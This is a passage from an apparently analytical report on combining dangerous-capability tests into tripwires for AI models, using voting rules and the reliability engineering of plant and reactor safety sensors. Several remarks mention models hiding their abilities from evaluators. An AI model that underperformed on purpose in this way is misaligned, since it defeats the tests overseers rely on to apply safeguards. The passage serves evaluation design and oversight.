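Counting the tests that fire gives each one the same weight, even when one is much more reliable than another. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (Yajnanarayana, Dwivedi and Händel, 2015) includes an example that combines three radio detectors with false-alarm rates of one in ten, one in ten thousand and one in ten million. An alarm from the last detector is much stronger evidence than an alarm from the first.

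The Chair-Varshney rule (1986) weights each test according to its own error rates. A test that fires contributes ln(p/q), and a test that doesn't fire contributes ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is negative for any useful test. The tripwire trips if the total exceeds ln((1 − prior)/(prior × R)). This is the same likelihood-ratio rule, with logarithms turning multiplication into addition.

Here is an invented example with three tests of one ability. It is easier to follow with multiplication.

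| Test | p | q | If it fires | If it doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public question set | 0.9 | 0.4 | × 2.25 | ÷ 6 |
| Unpublished question set | 0.8 | 0.1 | × 8 | ÷ 4.5 |
| Expert panel | 0.7 | 0.02 | × 35 | ÷ 3.3 |

With a 10 percent prior and a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false trip, the tripwire should trip when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.9. The ratio is 35 / (6 × 4.5), or about 1.3, if only the panel fires, and 5.5 if both question sets fire without the panel, so the tripwire trips in both cases. It doesn't trip if only the unpublished question set fires, because the ratio is then 0.4. The best rule is therefore "the panel, or both question sets", which isn't a k-of-3 rule for any k.

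The weighted rule is only slightly better than counting here. It produces 13.7 spurious trips per hundred models, compared with 14.2 for a plain 2-of-3 vote. Rahaman and Khan also found in their numerical example that the best counting rule came close to the best rule of any kind.

Counting does much worse when weak tests outnumber a strong one. Suppose one test has p = 0.9 and q = 0.02, and three others have p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, barely better than chance. With the same prior and error weights, the Chair-Varshney rule follows the strong test, and its expected errors are equivalent to 11.8 spurious trips per hundred models. The best counting rule, 2-of-4, has errors equivalent to 42. A developer who adds three easy benchmarks to one good study and then takes a vote therefore makes the tripwire worse.

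Chair-Varshney reduces to counting when all the tests have the same p and the same q, because every firing test then has the same weight. Abdelkader and colleagues add that the rule is optimal only for combining votes, and only if the error rates are known and the errors are independent. It can't recover the information lost when the tests turned scores into votes. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to dependent errors, but requires knowing the correlations as well.

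### Capping one error rate

Many designers won't want to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe or on the prior. The Neyman-Pearson approach lets them avoid both by setting a maximum for one error rate and then choosing the rule that minimizes the other.

Engineers usually cap the rate of false alarms. With a cap of 5 percent, the 2-of-4 rule narrowly fails because its spurious-trip rate is 5.2 percent. Moving to 3-of-4 meets the cap but raises misses from 2.7 to 18.1 percent. The textbook remedy is to trip whenever three or more tests fire and, when exactly two fire, to trip at random with 95 percent probability. A regulator would have trouble defending a decision made by lottery. It is better to raise each bound slightly, so that a test fires falsely about 9.8 percent of the time instead of 10. If the scores follow normal distributions, the 2-of-4 rule then meets the cap and still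 detects 97 percent of capable models.

For a dangerous capability, capping the miss rate seems more natural. A 5 percent cap allows the 2-of-4 rule. A 1 percent cap requires the any-rule, which has a 34 percent spurious-trip rate, unless the designer moves the bounds or adds tests.

A cap is easy to state and audit, but whoever chooses between 5 percent and 1 percent probably still needs some idea of how much harm a miss would do. A cap also ignores the prior probability that a model has the capability. Under the 2-of-4 rule, 67 percent of trips are genuine if one model in ten has the capability, but only 16 percent if one in a hundred does. In the second case, staff would see about five false alarms for every real one and may stop taking the tripwire seriously.

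A designer who can estimate costs but not the prior can use a minimax rule, which minimises the average cost under the worst possible prior. Gül and Zoubir (2016), in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*, study the case where both errors cost the same, which is solved by making the two error rates equal. In the four-test example, 2-of-4 comes closest to equal rates. If a miss costs more than about 13 times as much as a spurious trip, the minimax choice becomes the any-rule. With a 10 percent prior, that switch didn't happen until the ratio reached 103. The minimax switch comes much earlier because the rule has to account for the possibility that every model the developer tests is dangerous.

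### When nobody knows the error rates

All these methods use p and q, but nobody knows either figure well for AI tests. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it will usually be hard to estimate accurately how well a set of tests detects danger.

The detection rate is the harder of the two to estimate. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi, 2016) describes a similar problem for sensors that search for a target of unknown strength in an unknown place. Engineers can calculate the false-alarm rate from the sensor's own noise, but they usually can't calculate the detection rate because it depends on the target, which makes the Chair-Varshney rule impractical. Counting is a common fallback because it doesn't require the individual rates, though choosing k well still does.

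AI developers can estimate q by running their tests on older models that everyone agrees lack the capability, but the samples are small. If a test fires for none of 20 such models, its false-firing rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To estimate p, developers would need models that have the capability, and there are very few. OpenAI has judged that its Astra model reached the Critical cyber level, but it based that judgement partly on benchmarks, so using Astra to grade the same benchmarks would be circular.

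When known cases are lacking, evaluators can grade each test by how often it agrees with the others. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates each detector's error rates this way, treating the combined decision of the remaining detectors as the truth. However, this method would rate tests as highly accurate if they all missed the same thing.

There may be no single p to estimate, because a model just over the dangerous level is harder to detect than one far beyond it. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. If testing is equally thorough at every level, even their weaker set of tests has just under a 10 percent chance of never detecting that models have crossed the threshold. If testing becomes sparse above 6, perhaps because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 40 percent.

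The rates also depend on what the tripwire is meant to detect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert, so tests without experts may underestimate the risk. The same test could have a high detection rate for help to novices and a low one for help to experts. Any estimate will also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works now may work less well in a year. It also warns that a system that scores poorly on general benchmarks may still be dangerous in a particular area.

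The designer can't know p and q precisely, so it makes sense to vary them and see whether the choice of k changes. The next table does this for four equally good tests, with a 10 percent prior and a miss counted as ten times as bad as a spurious trip. Each entry is the average loss per hundred models, measured in spurious trips.

| p | q | Any-rule | 2-of-4 | 3-of-4 | All-rule | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
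| 0.8 | 0.1 | 31 | 7 | 18 | 59 | 2-of-4 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 31 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 3-of-4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 34 | 23 | 53 | 87 | 2-of-4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 44 | 52 | 82 | 97 | Any-rule |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 59 | 2-of-4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 69 | 34 | 26 | 60 | 3-of-4 |

The number of indicators that must fire, k, should be lower if the tests miss more than the designer thought, and higher if they fire falsely more often. Two analysts can therefore reason correctly from the same results and recommend opposite changes to the rule, if one worries that models are hiding their abilities and the other worries that they have memorised the answers.

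The 2-of-4 rule performs well despite this uncertainty. It is best in three of the six rows, and in the others its total error exceeds the best rule's by at most the equivalent of nine spurious trips per hundred models. That gap can reach 43 for the any-rule and 64 for the all-rule.

The case for the any-rule is stronger if false firings are rare enough to ignore. Bova and colleagues in effect use an any-rule, because their estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. They also assume that tests never fire falsely, which they say keeps the mathematics manageable. If q were zero, no rule would cause a spurious trip, and the any-rule would always be best because it misses least. Anyone who uses their estimator on real tests should first check the assumption of no false firings.

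How bad a miss is compared with a spurious trip affects the choice of rule even more than the error rates do. If a miss is as bad as 200 spurious trips instead of 10, the best rule changes in every row of the table. The any-rule becomes best in four rows, and 2-of-4 becomes best where the tests detect 95 percent of capable models. Where they detect only 40 percent, the developer should apply the safeguards whatever the tests find.

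## How process plants vote their safety sensors

AI developers have to choose k with only rough guesses about how often their tests err. Engineers at refineries, chemical plants and power stations face the same choice with safety sensors, but they can estimate error rates from maintenance records and have written standards to follow. Some of their practices would work for AI tests unchanged, but the rest depend on facts about sensors that aren't true of AI tests.

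### Sensors, logic and a valve

A safety instrumented function is an automatic safeguard that puts a process into a safe state when a measurement passes a set point. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides the equipment into sensors, a logic solver (the controller that determines from the sensor readings whether to act) and final elements, such as valves and pumps. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives an example with three pressure sensors, one controller and two valves. If at least two sensors read 48 bar or more, the controller signals both valves to close, and one working valve is enough to stop the flow.

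The safety function works only if the sensors, the controller and the valves all work, so its chance of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. If the valves fail one time in a hundred, no voting rule for the sensors can make the function more reliable than that. An AI tripwire likewise depends on its tests, the people who judge the results and the safeguards that follow, so a good choice of k doesn't help if the company ignores the trip.

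### Dangerous failures and safe failures

A sensor has a dangerous failure when it can no longer signal a trip. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a consultancy's guide, gives the example of a switch whose contacts have welded shut. The fault stays hidden until someone tests the switch or the plant needs it. A safe failure makes the sensor signal a trip when there is no hazard, as when a wire breaks in the switch's circuit. This stops the plant, which reveals the fault at once.

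Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a needless trip, though called "safe", can itself be dangerous, for example when an airbag inflates during normal driving. Ye adds that restarting a plant gives people more chances to make mistakes, and that operators who stop trusting a safety function may bypass it.

Engineers measure each kind of failure separately. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safety function won't act when a real hazard arises, averaged over the time between equipment tests. It corresponds to the miss rate of an AI tripwire. The spurious trip rate is the number of needless trips per year. For AI tests, the matching figure is a probability per assessment, because developers test at intervals while a plant's sensors run continuously.

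### Formulas for four voting rules

The simplest formulas assume that the sensors are identical, that they fail independently and that technicians test them all at the same time. They use three quantities:

- λDU is the number of dangerous failures per sensor per year that go undetected until the next test.
- λS is the number of safe failures per sensor per year.
- T is the time between tests, in years.

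| Rule | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 (a single sensor) | λDU × T / 2 | λS |
| 1oo2 (either of two) | (λDU × T)² / 3 | 2 × λS |
| 2oo2 (both of two) | λDU × T | 2 × λS² / (3 × λS + 2/T) |
| 2oo3 (any two of three) | (λDU × T)² | 6 × λS² / (5 × λS + 2/T) |

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the middle column in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A sensor's chance of having a hidden fault grows steadily from almost zero just after a test to about λDU × T by the next test, so its average is half of that. Under 1oo2, both sensors must have failed for the function to miss a hazard. The chance of that t years after a test is about (λDU × t)², which averages (λDU × T)² / 3 over the interval. Under 2oo2, a fault in either sensor is enough, so the single sensor's figure doubles. Under 2oo3, any two faulty sensors are enough, and there are three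 possible pairs, so the figure is three times that of 1oo2.

The 1oo2 figure is higher than the square of the single sensor's average, (λDU × T)² / 4, because the probability that each sensor has failed peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Staggering the tests reduces this effect.

1oo2 has twice the spurious trip rate of a single sensor because either sensor can stop the plant. Under 2oo2, a spurious trip occurs only if the second sensor fails safe while the first is still faulty. The 2/T in the formula comes from assuming that a faulty sensor waits half a test interval for repair on average.

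The trade magazine PTQ (2024) applies these formulas to sensors with 0.02 undetected dangerous failures and 0.01 safe failures per year, tested once a year. (The magazine prints the last two spurious-trip formulas without their brackets, but its results match the versions above.)

| Rule | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
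| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

PTQ warns readers to use the formulas only to compare the rules, not to design a real system. The formulas leave out faults that affect several sensors at once. Engineers usually account for these with a "beta factor", the share of failures common to all the sensors.

### Why two out of three is popular

Adding a second sensor improves one column of the table and worsens the other. With 1oo2, the function misses far fewer hazards than with a single sensor but has twice as many spurious trips. With 2oo2, spurious trips almost disappear, but the function misses twice as many hazards. A 2oo3 rule improves both columns, cutting the probability of failure by a factor of 25 and spurious trips by a factor of more than 30.

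Three is also the smallest number of sensors that can tolerate one failure of either kind. A k-of-n rule still trips when needed after up to n − k dangerous failures, and it doesn't trip needlessly after up to k − 1 safe failures. To tolerate at least one of each, k must be at least 2 and n must be at least k + 1, which is 3.

PTQ notes that 2oo3 still misses more hazards than 1oo2 and causes more spurious trips than 2oo2. In the table, both rates are about three times higher. The difference often matters little in practice because the standards set reliability targets in broad bands. The second-strictest of the four bands that Lundteigen lists runs from one failure in 10,000 demands to one in 1,000, and the table's figures for 1oo2 and 2oo3 both fall inside it. An engineer who chooses 2oo3 over 1oo2 therefore stays within the same band and avoids nearly all the needless shutdowns.

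A third sensor also helps to identify a faulty one, because the controller can compare each reading with the median. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, the operator can't tell which is wrong. *What Is Real RRF for 3 Sensors w Mid Value Select* (2021) gives an example in which an alarm sounds if a sensor differs from the median by more than 5 percent for more than five minutes, and technicians repair it within 72 hours. Quick repair greatly reduces spurious trips. Ye's version of the 2oo3 formula replaces half the test interval with the average time that a faulty sensor stays out of action. If that time is 72 hours, PTQ's sensors would cause about 0.000005 spurious trips per year instead of 0.0003.

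Kenexis recommends a single sensor wherever one is good enough, because it is the cheapest and easiest to maintain, so three sensors are not the right choice everywhere.

### When a sensor is faulty or missing

A 2oo3 system with one bad sensor keeps working, but under a different voting rule. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an extract from an engineering handbook, describes two cases. If the bad sensor is stuck voting to trip, one more vote is enough, so the other two sensors work as 1oo2. If it is stuck voting not to trip, both of the others must vote to trip, so they work as 2oo2.

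When technicians deliberately take one of three sensors out of service, the designer can choose how the remaining two vote. Counting the missing sensor as a vote to trip gives 1oo2, where either remaining sensor can cause a trip. Leaving its vote out while still requiring two gives 2oo2, where both must agree. In PTQ's example, falling back to 1oo2 would raise spurious trips from 0.0003 to 0.02 per year while the sensor is out, and falling back to 2oo2 would make the function 50 times as likely to miss a hazard.

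Operators under pressure to keep a plant running would tend to prefer 2oo2, so the standards make designers choose the voting logic beforehand. The original edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's process-safety standard (IEC, 2003), since revised, requires a written specification of the trip points, the logic, the rules for bypasses and how staff will clear them, and the highest acceptable spurious trip rate. Risknowlogy's *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* recommends also writing down the voting logic for each degraded state and what would then send the system to its safe state.

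The IEC standard also limits how long a plant can run with a known dangerous fault. If the remaining sensors can still perform the safety function, the process may continue during the repair, but only for the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation. After that, the operator must take an action listed in the specification, such as shutting down. If the function has no spare sensor, then during the repair the operator must add other protections that reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did.

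AI developers could adopt this practice almost unchanged. For example, a developer could run three tests of one ability, each with the 80 percent detection rate and 10 percent false-firing rate of the earlier examples.

| Rule | Misses a capable model | Trips for a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 4% | 19% |
| 2oo2 | 36% | 1% |
| 2oo3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Suppose the rule is 2oo3 and the third test isn't finished by the launch date. If the developer counts it as fired, the miss rate falls to 4 percent, but 19 percent of harmless models will trip the threshold. Counting it as not fired, like the skipped test in the earlier example, raises the miss rate to 36 percent. A company with no written policy for this case will probably drift into the second choice, because it looks like applying the old rule to the results it has. A better policy might give the developer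 a fixed number of weeks to finish the test, with extra precautions in the meantime, and count the test as fired if it is still unfinished after that.

The table also shows why AI developers shouldn't expect 2oo3 to help them as much as it helps a plant. It divided the chance of a miss by 25 for PTQ's sensors, but it only about halves the miss rate for these AI tests. Two sensors rarely miss the same hazard if each misses one in a hundred, but two tests that each miss one capable model in five will often miss the same model, even when their errors are independent.

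### A reactor that votes on ten conditions

Nuclear reactors combine voting with an any-rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes one design. Four separate channels of sensors measure each of several quantities, including reactor power, coolant flow and the water level in the steam generators. If two of the four channels show that the same quantity has reached its set point, the system shuts the reactor down. Any one of ten such conditions triggers a shutdown.

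The two votes must concern the same quantity. In the manual's example, a steam generator slowly loses pressure and releases steam into the containment building. Channel A detects high pressure in the building, and then channel C detects low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because each condition has only one vote. When channel D also detects low pressure in the steam generator, that condition has two votes and the reactor shuts down.

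This is the nested rule recommended above for AI indicators, and the example also shows a drawback of nesting. The readings from A and C were both signs of the same leak and were better evidence together than either was alone, but the logic couldn't combine them. A reactor's designers can accept this because a real leak gets worse, and other channels soon confirm it. With AI, a new reading comes only when someone runs another test, so a developer with one positive result for each of two related abilities should look for more evidence.

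The reactor has four channels instead of three because technicians have to test them while it runs. In a 2oo3 system, they would put the channel under test into its tripped state, which leaves 1oo2 and a higher risk of a needless shutdown. With four channels, they can bypass one and still have 2oo3. Staff bypass a channel with a key, and each of the ten conditions has at most one key, so they can't bypass two channels for the same condition at once. An AI developer could similarly run one more test than its rule requires, and let staff leave out only one test per ability.

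One of the ten conditions is a fast rise in power during startup. Its sensors are unreliable at extremely low power, so the system ignores them until power is high enough, then restores the trip automatically. The designers decided in advance when to disregard a measurement, and an AI developer could likewise decide in advance when a test is outdated and should be retired.

The other feature is a set point that moves. The trip for excessive power is normally set about 10 percentage points above the current power level. As operators raise power, an alarm sounds shortly before the trip, and they press a button to raise the set point. When power falls, the set point drops automatically. It can never rise above 106.5 percent of full power. Google's framework also lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has reached. With a fixed ceiling like the reactor's, a developer could move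 its early-warning bounds as models improve, but never past the level at which it has promised to act.

### Stuck tests and proof tests

AI tests can fail in much the same two ways as sensors. If a coding test's software tools crash, every model will score near zero, and the test is stuck low, like a switch with welded contacts. A test is stuck high if its bound is so easy that every new model passes it. As in a plant, a test that is stuck high is much easier to notice, because somebody has to deal with the trips.

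Memorised answers are a slightly different problem. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a broken sensor from a "false demand", in which a working sensor responds to the wrong thing, such as when reflected sunlight sets off a fire detector. A question set whose answers have leaked is also working normally, so repairing it won't help and testers need a different one.

Plants look for hidden dangerous failures with proof tests. Lundteigen explains that to test a pressure sensor, technicians close a valve to isolate it from the process and block its output so that the plant doesn't stop. They then use a pump to raise the pressure at the sensor to the set point and check that the controller registers it. In the formulas above, T is the time between these tests. If technicians tested PTQ's sensors every two years instead of every year, a single sensor's probability of failure would double, and that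 of a 2oo3 group would quadruple.

The AI counterpart is to run a capability test on a model known to have the ability and see whether the test detects it. Very few such models exist for the most dangerous abilities. But technicians can test a sensor without a real overpressure, and AI testers may be able to use substitutes too. They could give a biology question set to working scientists who have the relevant skills. If most of them score below the bound, the bound is too high or the questions are bad. Testers could also rerun the test on an older model whose score they already know, which would reveal broken tools.

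These substitutes would catch only some faults. Having scientists take a test can't reveal that the testers prompt models badly, or that a model is hiding what it can do. Plants have a similar problem. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that some parts can't be tested without destroying them and that some methods don't reveal every kind of fault.

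Even a small gap in a proof test matters, because the faults that the test misses accumulate. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to these calculations, treats such faults as lasting until someone replaces the equipment. Suppose a yearly test finds 90 percent of the dangerous faults in one of PTQ's sensors, and the sensor stays in place for 15 years. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.009 to the average probability of failure and the others contribute 0.015, for a total of 0.024. A perfect yearly test would give 0.01, less than half as much.

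### What AI tests lack

The formulas treat dangerous failures as random events with a steady rate, which is only an approximation even for sensors. The 61508 Association says failure rates for similar parts often vary by up to a factor of three either way, depending on where they are installed. If PTQ's dangerous failure rate were a third of the true rate, the 2oo3 figure would be a ninth of the true figure.

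AI tests don't have a failure rate in this sense, because a question set doesn't wear out. It usually fails because of how somebody designed or ran it, and it will fail in the same way every time until somebody changes it. Engineers call these systematic failures, and under the IEC standard, many of their causes can only be assessed qualitatively. So a developer can't calculate a miss rate by putting a test's age into λDU × T / 2. Developers have more reason to check a test when the models change than when a year has passed.

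AI tests are rarely identical, either. Three pressure sensors on the same pipe use the same units and set point, so their median is meaningful and an odd reading stands out. An expert panel and an uplift study have no common scale. Lundteigen and Rausand's 2oo3 formula for unequal sensors multiplies the failure rates in each pair, averages the three products and multiplies the result by T². If one of PTQ's sensors failed dangerously ten times as often as the other two, the group's probability of failure would rise from 0.0004 to 0.0028. However, a single fault is less likely to affect all the sensors if they are of different types. Lundteigen calls a mixture of technologies the ideal form of redundancy, though plants often use identical devices because they are more practical.

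Finally, most plants have a known safe state. In Ye's example it is a closed valve, and the controller can close it without human approval. The standard also requires the system to stay in that state until somebody resets it. AI developers could similarly keep safeguards in place until they meet written conditions for removing them. But the safe state of an AI model is harder to identify. Cancelling a launch doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights, and withdrawing a model that people already use to find and fix security flaws could leave their systems exposed.

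For equipment with no single safe state, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that suits the most critical mode of operation. For an unreleased model, that probably means securing the weights first and then deciding about the launch. For a model already in use, it may mean blocking the dangerous uses and allowing the rest. A tripwire therefore needs a separate written response for each case.

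## What correlated errors do to each rule

Good tests of the same ability should usually agree, because a more capable model tends to do better on both a question set and an expert panel. Error rates calculated by assuming that the tests err independently are wrong only if the tests also tend to make mistakes about the same models.

### Separating agreement from shared error

To look for shared errors, a designer has to hold the model's true status fixed. Tests A and B are conditionally independent if both of these equations hold:

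P(both fire | capable) = P(A fires | capable) × P(B fires | capable)

P(both fire | harmless) = P(A fires | harmless) × P(B fires | harmless)

The vertical bar means "given that the model is". If either equation does not hold, the tests are conditionally dependent. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the same relation for equipment, where two failures are positively dependent if each is more likely when the other has happened. A common cause, meaning one fault or condition that makes several tests err together, creates this dependence.

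Suppose half the models a developer tests have the capability, and two tests each fire for 80 percent of those models and 10 percent of the rest, with no shared errors. Both tests then fire for 64 percent of the capable models and 1 percent of the others, or 32.5 percent of all models. Each test fires for 45 percent of all models, so two unrelated tests would both fire for only about 20 percent. The correlation between the results is about 0.5, and it arises entirely because both tests detect the capability. A reviewer who finds a correlation like this across a developer's models can't conclude that the tests share a fault without looking at the capable models and the others separately.

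Errors can also coincide even when no test is faulty, because some capable models are harder to detect than others. Suppose each test detects 95 percent of models far beyond the dangerous level but only 65 percent of those just over it, and the two kinds are equally common. Each test still detects 80 percent of capable models on average, but the any-rule with four tests now misses 0.75 percent of them instead of 0.16 percent. With ten tests, the rule would miss only about one capable model in 70,000. Adding tests doesn't help, however, when a single cause makes all of them miss a model.

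### The beta-factor model

The beta factor that engineers use for such causes comes from a model that K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a sensor's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β) × λ, and a part common to all the sensors, β × λ. Rausand and Lundteigen give these formulas for the average probability of failure on demand:

1oo2: [(1 − β) × λDU × T]² / 3 + β × λDU × T / 2

2oo3: [(1 − β) × λDU × T]² + β × λDU × T / 2

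The last term is β times a single sensor's probability of failure. It is the same in both formulas because the model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor, so no voting rule can help.

The 37-question checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives estimates of β from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that fixing one or two weaknesses doesn't change the result. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its β values on operating experience instead.

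With a β of even 10 percent, the probability that a 1oo2 pair of PTQ's process-plant sensors fails on demand rises from 0.00013 to 0.0011. If failures were independent, adding a third sensor under a 1oo3 rule would divide the pair's failure probability by 67. With the common cause, it reduces that probability only from 0.0011 to 0.0010.

### Adjusting for the voting rule

In practice, a shared cause often disables some sensors but not others. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, therefore extended the model in its PDS method for calculating the reliability of safety systems. In this version, β is the probability that a second sensor has failed, given that one has. A new quantity, β₂, is the probability that a third has failed, given that two have.

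If Q is a single sensor's probability of failure, the probability that a common cause disables all three sensors is β₂ × β × Q. The probability that it disables a particular pair but not the third sensor is (1 − β₂) × β × Q. A 1oo3 group fails only when all three sensors do. A 2oo3 group also fails when any of the three pairs does, so its common-cause term is (3 − 2β₂) × β × Q. SINTEF sets β₂ at 0.5 based on expert judgement, so the multiplier of β × Q is 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce the multipliers for larger groups.

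| Sensors that must vote to trip | 2 sensors | 3 sensors | 4 sensors | 5 sensors | 6 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | – | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 4.5 |

For PTQ's sensors with a β of 10 percent, 2oo3 comes to 0.0013 under the standard model, only slightly worse than 1oo2. Under SINTEF's model it comes to 0.0024, about twice as bad as 1oo2. Both rules also fall into a weaker reliability band than they would if failures were independent.

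In another model, the shared cause is a series of shocks, such as power surges, each of which may disable any given sensor. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, a shock disables each of three sensors with probability 0.2. It disables all three 0.8 percent of the time and at least two 10.4 percent of the time, so shocks disable a 2oo3 group 13 times as often as a 1oo3 group. To estimate how often shocks happen, plant staff would have to record even those that did no damage, which few would think to do.

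### Why shared failures help some rules

exida, a company that makes software for these calculations, answers a customer who noticed that raising β made a 2oo2 system look better. The formula for 2oo2 is

(1 − β) × λDU × T + β × λDU × T / 2 = (1 − β/2) × λDU × T

so the result does fall as β rises. For PTQ's sensors, it goes from 0.02 when β is zero to 0.019 when β is 10 percent, and to 0.01 if the sensors always fail together.

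Suppose each of two sensors is broken for ten days a year. A 2oo2 system needs both sensors working, so it is down for 20 days if they break at different times but only ten if they break together. A 1oo2 system needs only one, so it is never down if they break at different times but is down for ten days if they break together.

Correlated errors have the reverse effect on spurious trips. Two simultaneous false alarms cause one shutdown under 1oo2, while two separate ones would cause two. Under 2oo2, simultaneous ones cause a shutdown and separate ones usually don't. If 10 percent of PTQ's safe failures were common to both sensors, spurious trips would fall from 0.02 to 0.019 per year under 1oo2 and rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0011 under 2oo2.

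### A cause that silences all four tests

The same thing happens with four AI tests that each detect 80 percent of capable models. Suppose that for 5 percent of capable models, one cause silences all four tests, perhaps because the same team prompts the model badly in each. Each test's overall detection rate is still 80 percent, so it must be 0.8/0.95, or 84.2 percent, when the cause is absent. The any-rule then misses

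0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ = 5.06 percent

of capable models, and the all-rule detects 0.95 × 0.842⁴, or 47.8 percent.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 2-of-4 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 3-of-4 | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| All-rule | 59.0% | 52.2% |

Correlated errors make the any-rule miss about 30 times as many capable models, while the all-rule's miss rate falls by seven percentage points. Each column adds up to 80 percent. Li and Hai (2026) explain why in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. If exactly three of the four tests fire, three of the four rules trip. The average detection rate of the four rules therefore always equals that of a single test, so correlation can only move misses from one rule to another.

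The all-rule improves only because the shared cause accounts for some of the misses the tests already had. If the shared cause added new misses instead, each test would detect only 76 percent of capable models, and the all-rule's detection rate would fall to 39 percent.

Adding more tests that share the cause can't bring misses below 5 percent under any of these rules. A fifth test reduces the any-rule's misses only from 5.06 to 5.01 percent, whereas with independent errors the rule would miss 0.03 percent. If a share β of each test's misses comes from a cause that makes them all miss, the rule's miss rate can't fall below β × (1 − p), where 1 − p is each test's miss rate. Here β is 25 percent, because the shared cause accounts for 5 of each test's 20 percentage points of misses. To keep the any-rule's misses to 1 percent or less with tests like these, a designer needs a β below 5 percent.

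A milder cause might make every test less likely to fire without silencing it. Li and Hai model this with a shared factor that shifts all the scores up or down. In their model, adding tests under the any-rule eventually catches every capable model, but it also eventually trips for every harmless one. A majority vote has a floor of its own, because its error rate can't fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

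where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the scores behind the votes. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, even an unlimited number of tests would miss 14 percent of capable models.

Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical calculation can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. The 0.16 percent miss rate obtained by multiplying the miss rates of four tests, each of which misses one capable model in five, looks like such a figure.

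### A cause that makes all four fire

Suppose a different cause makes all four tests fire on 5 percent of harmless models. Each test still fires on 10 percent of harmless models overall, so it fires on 5.3 percent of those the cause doesn't affect.

| Rule | Spurious trips, independent errors | Spurious trips, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| 2-of-4 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
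| 3-of-4 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| All-rule | 0.01% | 5.0% |

This time the any-rule benefits. The all-rule loses nearly all its protection against spurious trips, the main reason to choose it. It still misses about half of capable models and now trips for one harmless model in 20.

If both causes are present, they also change the probability that a model has the capability when a given number of tests fire. The next table assumes that 10 percent of the models tested have the capability.

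| Tests that fire | Probability of the capability, independent errors | Probability of the capability, with both shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 26% | 44% |
| 3 | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 51% |

It is weaker evidence when all four tests fire than when only three do, because the shared fault may have set off all four, but it must be absent if one test doesn't fire. In Li and Hai's model, unanimous approval can likewise be weaker evidence of quality than approval by all but one, if errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones. A 51 percent chance of a dangerous capability is still ample reason to trip the threshold, but a developer who sees all four tests fire should look for a shared fault before treating the capability as confirmed.

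Correlated errors also make a clean result less reassuring. When no test fires, the capability is about 27 times as likely to be present as we would calculate by assuming independent errors.

### How the best k moves

Shared errors change how bad a miss must be, relative to a spurious trip, to justify a lower k. The figures below use the same four tests and 10 percent prior.

| Shared causes | 2-of-4 beats 3-of-4 if a miss is worse than | Any-rule beats 2-of-4 if a miss is worse than | Safeguards without testing are best if a miss is worse than |
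|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 spurious trips | 103 | 3,700 |
| One silences all tests | 4.3 | 208 | 135 |
| One makes all tests fire | 0.8 | 60 | 4,300 |
| Both | 1.3 | 121 | 136 |

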